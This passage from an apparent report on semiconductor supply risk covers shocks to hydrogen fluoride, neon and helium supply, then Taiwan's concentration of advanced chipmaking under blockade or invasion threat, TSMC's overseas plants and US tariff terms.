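The dispute hurt Japanese suppliers more visibly than Korean chipmakers. Morita's annual profit fell by 90 percent. The operating profit of Stella Chemifa, another maker of hydrogen fluoride, fell by 88 percent in the third quarter of 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Independence from Japanese suppliers also raised Korean firms' costs. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, estimated that they had been paying 110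 or 120 won for goods they could have bought for 100.

The timing was also lucky for chipmakers. Memory was oversupplied in 2019, and SK Hynix was cutting DRAM production because it could not sell enough, according to Asia Times. During shortages like those of 2026, a month without hydrogen fluoride would have cost chipmakers far more.

The dispute ended in March 2023, after South Korea proposed a way to compensate the victims without payment from the Japanese companies. Japan restored the old licensing system, and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japan's trade ministry credited improvements in South Korea's export controls (METI, *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held*, 2023). Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports recovered to just over 20 percent that year, about half its earlier level.

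### Neon from Ukraine

The lasers in DUV lithography machines run on a mixture of gases that is mostly neon. An electric discharge makes small amounts of argon or krypton combine with fluorine and give off ultraviolet light. The fluorine gradually reacts with the chamber and contaminates the gas, so plants have to keep replacing the mixture. EUV machines make their light from tin, without neon.

Air contains only about 18 parts per million of neon, so a producer has to process some 55,000 cubic metres of air for each cubic metre of the gas. Steelworks already separate large volumes of air to get oxygen for their furnaces, and they can collect neon as a by-product. Before the war, Russian steelworks supplied much of the crude neon and Ukrainian firms purified it for chipmakers, according to Fortune (2022).

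Two Ukrainian neon producers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped work after Russia invaded in February 2022. Together they made 45 to 54 percent of the world's chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* puts Ukraine's share of all neon at 50 to 70 percent. Neon prices rose 600 percent after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, then fell back fairly quickly. By early 2022 they had again risen "several-fold", according to Tom's Hardware.

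The earlier shock had led some chipmakers to find other suppliers, and Ukraine had lost about 20 percent of the world market by 2022, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). American plants had changed less and still relied on Ukraine for nearly all their neon. The American market for these laser gases was worth only about $40 million a year, which gave new producers little reason to enter.

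No large chipmaker is known to have stopped a production line for lack of neon. The largest firms had learned from the pandemic to stockpile materials, and ChannelNews' *Shortages Helped Chipmakers Stockpile For Ukraine War* put their reserves at up to three months. Other estimates of neon stocks ranged from one to twelve months, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which thought smaller firms were more exposed. Dealers did run short. Daito Medical Gas, a Japanese supplier, told the Financial Times that it had "no rare gases to sell", according to The Deep Dive.

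Samsung and SK Hynix could get neon from China, which had added a lot of capacity over the previous decade. A South Korean steelmaker had also set up a new source in January 2022, a month before the invasion, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry. By October, Korean producers supplied about 40 percent of SK Hynix's neon. As with Soulbrain's plant, the replacement arrived quickly because work on it had begun before the crisis. Demand for chips also weakened during 2022, which made the remaining neon last longer.

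KPMG (2022) suggested that chipmakers invest in recycling. A plant can collect the used laser gas, remove the fluorine and other impurities, and mix it again. A plant that recovers 70 percent of its neon needs to buy only 30 percent as much, so a three-month stock would last ten months. Neon suits recycling because a plant uses nearly all of it in one kind of machine.

### Helium from Qatar

Helium has many more uses in a chip plant. During etching, a wafer sits in a vacuum on a holder that touches it at only a few points, while plasma heats it from above. The machine feeds helium into the gap behind the wafer to carry the heat away, because helium conducts heat very well and reacts with almost nothing. Plants also use helium to carry reactive chemicals into deposition chambers and to find leaks. According to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*,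 Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in its plant use helium.

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in the same rock as natural gas. When a plant cools natural gas to about −162 °C to make liquefied natural gas (LNG), the methane liquefies but the helium stays a gas, so the plant can separate it. Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, second only to the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

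The war stopped most of that supply. Qatar halted production at its Ras Laffan gas complex at the beginning of March 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked its shipments. Iranian strikes that month also caused damage that will cut Qatar's helium exports by 14 percent and could take five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. The rest of the plant could restart within weeks of the strait reopening. But Qatar's LNG exports in September were still less than a quarter of their pre-war average and were heading lower in October, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). Qatar collects helium as it liquefies gas, so its helium output is also low. A new LNG production line should start producing in early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy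 is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026).

Before the war, producers could make about 207 million cubic metres of helium a year and customers wanted about 176 million, according to Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium*. Without Qatar's 63 million, the shortfall would be about 32 million, or 18 percent of demand. The shortage outside China may be worse, because Russia sends much of its helium there and both countries have restricted exports. China's export ban, introduced on 10 July, is meant to be temporary (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). In October the United States declared helium a critical material.

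Taiwan was the most exposed of the large buyers. It got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July 2026 the United States had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American exports had risen by 70 percent by October. The quick switch was easier because chipmakers had already approved helium from ExxonMobil, the only qualified source besides Qatar.

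Smaller customers have run short of helium. The American supplier Airgas told one customer in March that it would deliver at most half the usual amount, and a University of Chicago laboratory had to choose which of its magnets to keep cold. One of Polar's three suppliers is also rationing helium. Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) reports that an executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chip tools, said in March that the shortage was already affecting production there.

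There is little evidence on the largest chipmakers, because they don't publish their helium stocks and six companies control most of the helium trade. But TSMC's sales kept growing and SK Hynix shipped more DRAM in the third quarter than in the second, so any loss of output must have been small. These companies can also outbid almost anyone for helium. Chip plants use about a fifth of the world's supply, 38 million cubic metres a year. Even at an assumed price of $50 a cubic metre, well above normal, that would cost $1.9 billion, about 1 percent of the three big memory makers' operating profit in one quarter.

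High helium prices do little to increase supply, because most producers run their plants to sell natural gas. If Qatar sold 80 million tonnes of LNG a year at $500 a tonne, it would earn $40 billion. Its helium, at $15 a cubic metre, would bring in less than $1 billion, so even tripling the helium price would hardly affect how much gas Qatar liquefies. Algeria has the equipment to recover 50 million cubic metres of helium a year but produced only 11 million in 2025, because its LNG plants run at less than 40 percent of capacity. A few companies, including Pulsar in Minnesota, are drilling specifically for helium, but Pulsar's president says a find takes years to bring to market.

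### Stocks and recovery times

A stock lasts longer if only part of the supply is lost. If a firm holds enough for M months of normal use and loses a share s of its supply, the stock lasts M ÷ s months. Three months of neon would have lasted six months after the loss of half the supply, roughly long enough to approve new sources. Two months of photoresist would have lasted little more than two months without supplies from Japan.

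Helium is harder to store. Its containers keep it liquid for only 35 to 40 days, so a chipmaker that filled its containers just before losing half its supply could cover the gap for 70 to 80 days. The war had lasted nine months by the end of November. Suppliers can keep helium much longer in underground salt caverns, but only three exist, two in the United States and one in Germany.

Stockpiling during a crisis can make it worse for others, because a firm that doubles its orders, as Korean photoresist buyers did in July 2019, leaves less for those who order later. Reserves help most when buyers build them during a glut, as they could have done with helium in 2024 and 2025.

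| Input | What a new supplier needed | How long replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid hydrogen fluoride | a way to reach very high purity | under a year, with a plant already under construction |
| EUV photoresist | a recipe matched to each chipmaker's process | still mostly Japanese after six years |
| Neon | purification equipment and a large air-separation plant | months, with some capacity already in place |
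| Helium | a gas field containing helium, and usually an LNG plant | months to switch to American supply; up to five years to repair Qatar's damaged capacity |

New suppliers could match the purity of hydrogen fluoride more easily than the recipe for a photoresist. A chipmaker can measure the impurities in a new supplier's hydrogen fluoride, but a new photoresist changes how every fine pattern prints, so the chipmaker has to adjust its process to suit the new resist. Even Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, one of the leading Japanese suppliers, says it takes up to two years to develop a new photoresist. The supply of by-product gases depends on the industries that produce them. Many countries have large steelworks that could supply neon, but few have gas fields rich enough in helium.

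In each case chipmakers could still buy from another seller, even if it was only a Japanese company's Belgian venture. They could not do that if they lost an input that only one company makes, such as ASML's EUV machines. Even at a higher price, they would have to wait for another company to develop the product. EUV photoresist came closest to this situation, but Japan kept approving shipments, so the dispute gives no evidence of how long Samsung's EUV lines could have run without it.

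## Taiwan, where most leading-edge fabrication sits under military threat

Chipmakers found other sources of neon and helium within months, but replacing the plants in Taiwan would take years. China claims the island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since August 2022, its ships and aircraft have repeatedly rehearsed a blockade. In January 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the concentration of high-end chipmaking in Taiwan "the single biggest point of single failure" in the world economy.

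### How much Taiwan makes

Bessent put Taiwan's share of high-end chips at 97 percent. The more common figure is 92 percent, from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. That figure is Taiwan's share of 2019 capacity at processes below 10 nm. Only TSMC and Samsung ran such processes then, and Samsung's plants in South Korea accounted for the other 8 percent.

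Since then Samsung has expanded, Intel has started making chips with EUV machines in the United States and Ireland, and TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports TrendForce estimates for 2023 that give Taiwan a smaller share, partly because they include older processes. The figures below for individual processes are rough calculations from Epoch AI's estimates.

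| Process | Taiwan's share of world output or capacity | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm and below | 68% | 2023 |
| All processes that use EUV | 80% | 2023 |
| 5 nm family | about 80% | 2025 |
| 3 nm | about 90% | 2025 |

According to Epoch AI, TSMC has about 90 percent of world capacity at 5 nm and below, and it makes all its 3 nm wafers in Taiwan. TSMC planned its first Arizona plant for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. That is a tenth of the 2.4 million 5 nm-family wafers the world made in 2025, which leaves Taiwan with about 80 percent.

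No good figure exists yet for 2 nm. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC will probably still make the most, because it has more customers and better yields.

The AI industry depends on Taiwan more than these shares suggest. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon all use TSMC for their main accelerators, and TSMC does nearly all its advanced packaging on the island. Micron also uses Taiwan as a core base for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026). Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore, and his book is partly an argument for supporting the island, but most of its capacity figures come from TrendForce and ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute.

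### Why the plants are there

When a machine fails in one of TSMC's Taiwanese plants, the company can get a part or a specialist within an hour, according to its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou. Delays are expensive because an idle plant costs nearly as much to own as a running one. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) counts 189 chip companies in the science park at Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. Most of TSMC's main suppliers have factories on the island, and its plants there are all within three hours' drive of each other.

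Engineers are just as concentrated. About 87 percent of TSMC's staff work in Taiwan, and the company runs 57 semiconductor programmes at 17 local universities. It develops each new process in Taiwan and starts volume production nearby, so when a step fails, the people who designed it can go and see why. Nearly 7,000 staff will work at its main research centre. Taiwan's government also helps by issuing permits in about half the time they take in the United States.

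Taiwan built its chipmaking cluster over four decades. The cluster doesn't depend on geology, so another country could in principle build one too. But suppliers moved to Taiwan because others were already there, so a newcomer has to attract many firms at once.

### What a blockade would do

China could stop most shipping to Taiwan without invading. Its coast guard could order ships to submit to inspection, or its navy could declare the surrounding waters closed. Insurers would probably withdraw cover, and most commercial ships would stay away.

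In a blockade, Taiwan's electricity would fail first. The island imports more than 95 percent of its energy, and gas-fired stations generate nearly half its electricity. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, war-gamed a series of blockades in 2025 and estimated that Taiwan's gas would last about ten days and its coal about seven weeks. Once both ran out, Taiwan would have about a fifth of its normal electricity. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the normal supply, so keeping its plants running would take about half of what was left, in competition with hospitals, water pumps and telephones.

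A chip plant's air filters, pumps and cooling systems have to run constantly, and a power cut can ruin the wafers inside its machines. A 3 nm wafer spends three months or more in the plant, so at 2025 production rates Taiwan would have about 315,000 unfinished 3 nm wafers at any moment, worth some $6 billion once finished.

Other supplies would run out at different times. The estimates of chemical stocks below are based on the assumption that Taiwanese plants keep about as much as chipmakers did in earlier crises.

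| Supply | How long stocks might last | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 10 days | nearly half of Taiwan's electricity |
| Liquid helium | 35–40 days | etching and other steps that need helium |
| Coal | 7 weeks | most of the remaining electricity |
| Chemicals, photoresist and laser gases | 1–3 months | cleaning, etching and lithography |
| Machine parts | weeks to months | one machine after another |

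As long as an airport stayed open, flying chips out of Taiwan would be easier than flying fuel in. A finished wafer weighs about 128 grams, so all the 3 nm wafers made worldwide in 2025 weighed about 180 tonnes, less than two large cargo planes can carry. Taiwan uses roughly 60,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas a day, which would take hundreds of flights a day to deliver.

China might prefer inspecting ships and letting most of them pass to imposing a full blockade. Chip plants could keep working, and China could delay a gas tanker whenever it wanted a concession. Taiwan could prepare for either by storing more gas, keeping more coal plants ready or reopening nuclear reactors. These measures cost money but don't require new technology.

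### An invasion or an earthquake

In an invasion the plants would probably stop within hours, even if no missile hit them. Staff would go home or join the army, and fighting would damage the power grid. Capturing the buildings would give China little. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invader would find the plants "not operable", because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could switch off the EUV machines remotely.

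Rebuilding elsewhere would take years. If half of the 250 to 300 EUV machines in use at the start of 2026 were in Taiwan, replacing them would take about two years of ASML's output at its 2026 rate. New plants take three years or more, and TSMC's engineers might be unable to leave the island to run them.

Earthquakes have done far less damage than a war would. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Hualien in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours. It lost about 3 billion Taiwan dollars ($92 million), and a smaller but closer earthquake in January 2025 cost it 5.3 billion. Each loss was well under 1 percent of a quarter's revenue. A large earthquake directly beneath Hsinchu or Tainan would be much worse, but the roads, power and foreign suppliers would come back, and engineers could start repairs the same day.

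### What the loss would cost

Estimates of the economic damage differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because they measure different events.

Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate in May 2023 that a halt to TSMC's production would cost the world $600 billion to $1 trillion a year for the first few years. The estimate is less than 1 percent of world output and counts only losses from the missing chips. TSMC's revenue has more than doubled since, so the same method would probably give a higher figure now.

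Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10.2 percent of world output, in its first year. It assumed that the United States would join the fighting, and it counted disrupted shipping, sanctions and falling financial markets as well as lost chips. It put the cost of a blockade without a war at 5 percent. In the war scenario, Taiwan's economy shrinks by 40 percent, South Korea's by 23.3, China's by 16.7 and America's by 6.7. These estimates depend heavily on how far the United States and China would cut off trade with each other, which can't be known in advance.

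Patel and colleagues use a simpler measure, revenue from hardware that needs TSMC's chips. Eight of the ten largest companies in the world rely on TSMC, and such hardware accounts for more than a third of the ten companies' combined $2 trillion in revenue. The article equates this with 3 percent of American GDP, which is too high, because much of the revenue comes from other countries and GDP does not count the cost of purchased parts. The 2021 chip shortage gives a better sense of scale. An American official estimated that it cost the United States about $240 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, though it lasted only months and mostly involved cheap, older chips.

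Losing Taiwan's chip production would affect AI companies differently from carmakers. Existing data centres would keep running, so AI services would continue but could not grow. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, a year without new chips would leave it at half the level it would otherwise have reached.

### Whether dependence protects Taiwan

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a *silicon shield*, a term the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000. The argument is that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would help defend Taiwan for the same reason. Liu said in 2023 that China and the United States "all hope that TSMC is around", according to the Taipei Times.

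American export controls have cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's advanced AI processors, so China would lose less from a halt in TSMC's production than it would have in 2019. It would still lose heavily from a war. Bloomberg estimates that China's economy would suffer two and a half times as much as America's, mostly for reasons other than chips.

The second part assumes that countries would go to war over a supply of chips. Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts it. In an interview reported by NOWnews, he said that allies might help Taiwan because of its position in the island chain off China's coast, and that TSMC dislikes talk of shields because a shield is the first thing an enemy hits. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the chips could draw the United States into a war.

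There is good evidence that chips would not cause a war over Taiwan. The Chinese government has claimed the island since 1949, and TSMC did not exist until 1987. China shelled Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s, and its 2005 law on the use of force against Taiwan concerns secession. Chips could still affect when China acted, or whether it chose a blockade over an invasion.

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade can make war more likely. A state that relies on trade, in his account, stays peaceful while it expects the trade to continue and becomes dangerous when it expects to be cut off. Suppose peace is worth 100 to a country if trade continues and 30 if it stops, while war is worth 50. If the country thinks trade has a 90 percent chance of continuing, it expects 93 from peace (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30) and has no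 reason to fight. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects only 44 from peace and does better by going to war. War becomes the better choice when the chance falls below about 29 percent.

One of Copeland's main cases is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States and attacked in 1941 after an American embargo. Some Chinese commentators have reasoned the same way about chips. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-linked research centre in Beijing, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

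But the comparison with oil is limited, because Japan could capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and pump from them, whereas an invasion would stop TSMC's plants. In the terms of the example, losing access to chips makes peace worth less to China without making war worth more. China has also answered four years of tightening controls with subsidies and mineral restrictions rather than war. Copeland's theory better supports a narrower worry, that a China that gets nothing from TSMC has less reason to spare its plants and would know that their destruction would hurt the United States more than China.

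### The proposal to destroy the plants

In a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They thought that China could withstand sanctions but not the sudden loss of its chip supply. To make the threat believable, they suggested a system that would destroy the plants automatically once an invasion began, and plans to evacuate the engineers.

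The proposal adds little if the plants would stop anyway, since China would lose the chips with or without explosives. The 2022 controls also cut China off from many of the chips that the threat was meant to put at risk. A threat to chips is unlikely to deter a government that wants the island for other reasons.

Taiwan would suffer most of the harm from destroying its chip plants. After the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister said that its forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities. Young fears that the United States might destroy the plants so that Arizona has the only advanced ones left. No American government has adopted such a plan, but talk of it makes Taiwanese people less likely to trust the United States.

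### TSMC's plants abroad

Most governments have preferred to reduce the damage that a halt would do, by paying or pressing TSMC to build elsewhere. These plants were running or under way in December 2026:

| Plant | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm or its successor, A16 | around 2030 |
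| Kumamoto, Japan, first | 12–28 nm | since 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | 12–28 nm | late 2027 |

TSMC's German plant and its first Japanese plant make chips for cars, cameras and industrial machines, so they do almost nothing to protect the supply of AI processors. TSMC planned to run an older process at its second Japanese plant but later switched it to 3 nm.

TSMC has raised its planned investment in the United States from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. On 4 December 2026, Wei and President Trump broke ground on the fifth phase in Arizona, where TSMC plans 12 fabrication and packaging plants and a research centre, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*. Trump gave the total as $365 billion. TSMC corrected the figure, and the "additional" $100 billion that Wei announced that day was the same money he had promised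 in July, according to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026).

Making chips costs more in Arizona than in Taiwan. TSMC forecasts that its plants abroad will lower its overall gross margin by three to four points. If those plants made 15 percent of its output and charged Taiwanese prices, their gross margin would be 20 to 27 points lower than in Taiwan. A wafer that sells for $100 and costs $34 to make in Taiwan would then cost $54 to $61 to make abroad. Customers pay some of the difference. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company 5 to 20 percent more.

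TSMC set up an earlier American plant, WaferTech in Washington state, in 1996 and needed four years to get it running normally. Even then, margins stayed 20 to 25 percent below those on the same products in Taiwan. In Arizona, most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not opened factories by late 2025, and the company relies on a contractor, Linde, for gases that it handles itself in Taiwan. A fault at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the Arizona plant and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The plant's profit fell that quarter to $1.4 million, from $140 million in the previous one.

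The quality of the chips has been less of a problem. In 2024 TSMC's American chief reported that the Arizona plant's yield was about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. The comparison favors Arizona because it started with a process that Taiwan had already been refining for two years and made mostly small chips, but the result still shows that American workers can run such a plant.

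### Taiwan's rule on its newest processes

Taiwan's government requires TSMC to keep its plants abroad one or two generations behind the newest process in production at home, a policy officials call the "N-1" or "N-2" rule. According to 蕃新聞, a Taiwanese news site, the law also lists processes at 14 nm and below, and packaging methods such as CoWoS, as core national technologies, and people who leak them can go to prison for up to 12 years.

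The stricter version, the N-2 rule, would hardly change TSMC's plans. TSMC intends to mass-produce A16 in Taiwan before the second Arizona plant opens in 2027. If A16 counts as a generation, the 3 nm chips from Arizona would then be two generations behind. By 2030 TSMC should be making the next process, A14, which would put 2 nm two generations behind as well. TSMC would break the rule only if it started A16 in Arizona early. It would probably keep new processes near its researchers even without a rule, but the rule would matter if an American president demanded the newest process.

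### Tariffs and the terms with the United States

The Trump administration has used the threat of tariffs to speed up the move. Under a memorandum signed on 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government will guarantee up to $250 billion in credit for further investment. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and promised Taiwan favourable treatment under any tariff on chips.

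The Supreme Court ruled in February that the emergency law behind the general tariffs did not authorise them. The chip terms rest on a different law, Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Baker McKenzie explains that while a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it can import 2.5 times the plant's planned output free of the chip tariff. Once the plant opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity, according to Automotive Logistics.

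For example, a company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free during construction. Once the plant opened, the company could import 30,000 duty-free and make 20,000 there, for the same total. It would therefore have to make 40 percent of its American customers' chips in the United States to avoid paying any duty.

The allowances are worth little without a broad tariff, and so far there is only the narrow 25 percent tariff of January 2026. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a wider one was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American production, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The threat alone has already had an effect. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, said of moving abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that",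 according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026).

### How much dependence remains in 2030

Lutnick proposed in 2025 that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips America uses, and Taiwan refused. In July 2026 Trump predicted that the United States would make 40 to 60 percent of the world's chips by the end of his term in January 2029, according to Chen, Lien and colleagues, in *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production*. Forecasts based on actual construction plans are much lower:

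| Forecast | What it counts | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRI, 2029 | world capacity, 2–6 nm | 61% | 16% |
| TrendForce, 2030 | world capacity, 16 nm and below | 56% | 24% |
| Taiwan's economy ministry, 2030 | TSMC's advanced capacity | 85% | 15% |
| Taiwan's economy ministry, 2036 | TSMC's advanced capacity | 80% | 20% |

TrendForce's forecast, as given in Tung's book, differs slightly from the version SemiMedia reports, which has 55 percent for Taiwan and about 28 for the United States. The ministry made its forecasts before TSMC added $100 billion in July, so the American share in 2036 may be higher than forecast. The 2030 share will not change much, because plants that TSMC starts now will open around then or later. TSMC also plans 16 fabrication and packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

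The world figures imply that losing Taiwan in 2029 would leave 39 percent of capacity at 2 to 6 nm, compared with perhaps 15 percent if it were lost now. But much of the remaining capacity would belong to Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, which cannot make chips designed for TSMC's processes. The ministry's figures are a better guide for a company like NVIDIA, and they imply that TSMC would lose about 85 percent of its advanced capacity.

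The rest could still matter a lot to AI companies if they got all of it. If the second Arizona plant made 30,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, that would be enough for about 6.5 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, using Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. That is a third of what he expects the United States to build in 2026. Phone and PC makers would get nothing from the plant, and the government would probably have to order that allocation.

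Wafers for AI chips made in Arizona have been sent to Taiwan for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processors to their memory. In early 2026, TSMC was still seeking a permit for its first packaging plant in Arizona. Unless TSMC or a contractor such as Amkor finishes enough American packaging lines by 2030, the United States could have processors that it can't package domestically. The Arizona plants also depend on Taiwan for materials and experienced engineers.

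### Taiwan's worry about losing its protection

Many Taiwanese people fear that the United States will care less about defending the island once it can make its own chips. They also worry about Taiwan's chip industry. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC needs senior engineers from Taiwan to start its American plants, and that small suppliers cannot afford to follow it. If large suppliers leave and small ones lose orders, the one-hour supplier network could weaken at home before another exists abroad.

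The American case for moving production is that a country should not rely on plants that a rival could shut down in ten days. Moving some production also helps Taiwan in one respect, because a blockade would give China less leverage if the rest of the world could get by without the island for a while. Taiwan may also be unable to host all the growth. Young notes that it is short of electricity and that its low birth rate will leave it short of workers.

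If 85 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity is still in Taiwan in 2030, as forecast, the United States will have nearly as much reason to protect the island as it does now. The Taiwanese worry about losing that protection becomes more serious in the late 2030s, if Arizona can package its own chips and run recent processes without help from Taiwan. Even then, the United States may have other reasons to support Taiwan, since it committed itself by law to supplying the island with arms in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded.

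Taiwan's own defences probably matter more than where the plants are. *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House National Security Council official, told a Taipei forum in June 2026 that Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for now, but that spending too little on defence would be a concern. He meant spending on relatively cheap weapons, such as mines and mobile missiles, that would increase an invader's losses in a landing. More gas storage would help in a blockade by giving the government longer before it had to choose between supplying its chip plants and supplying its people.
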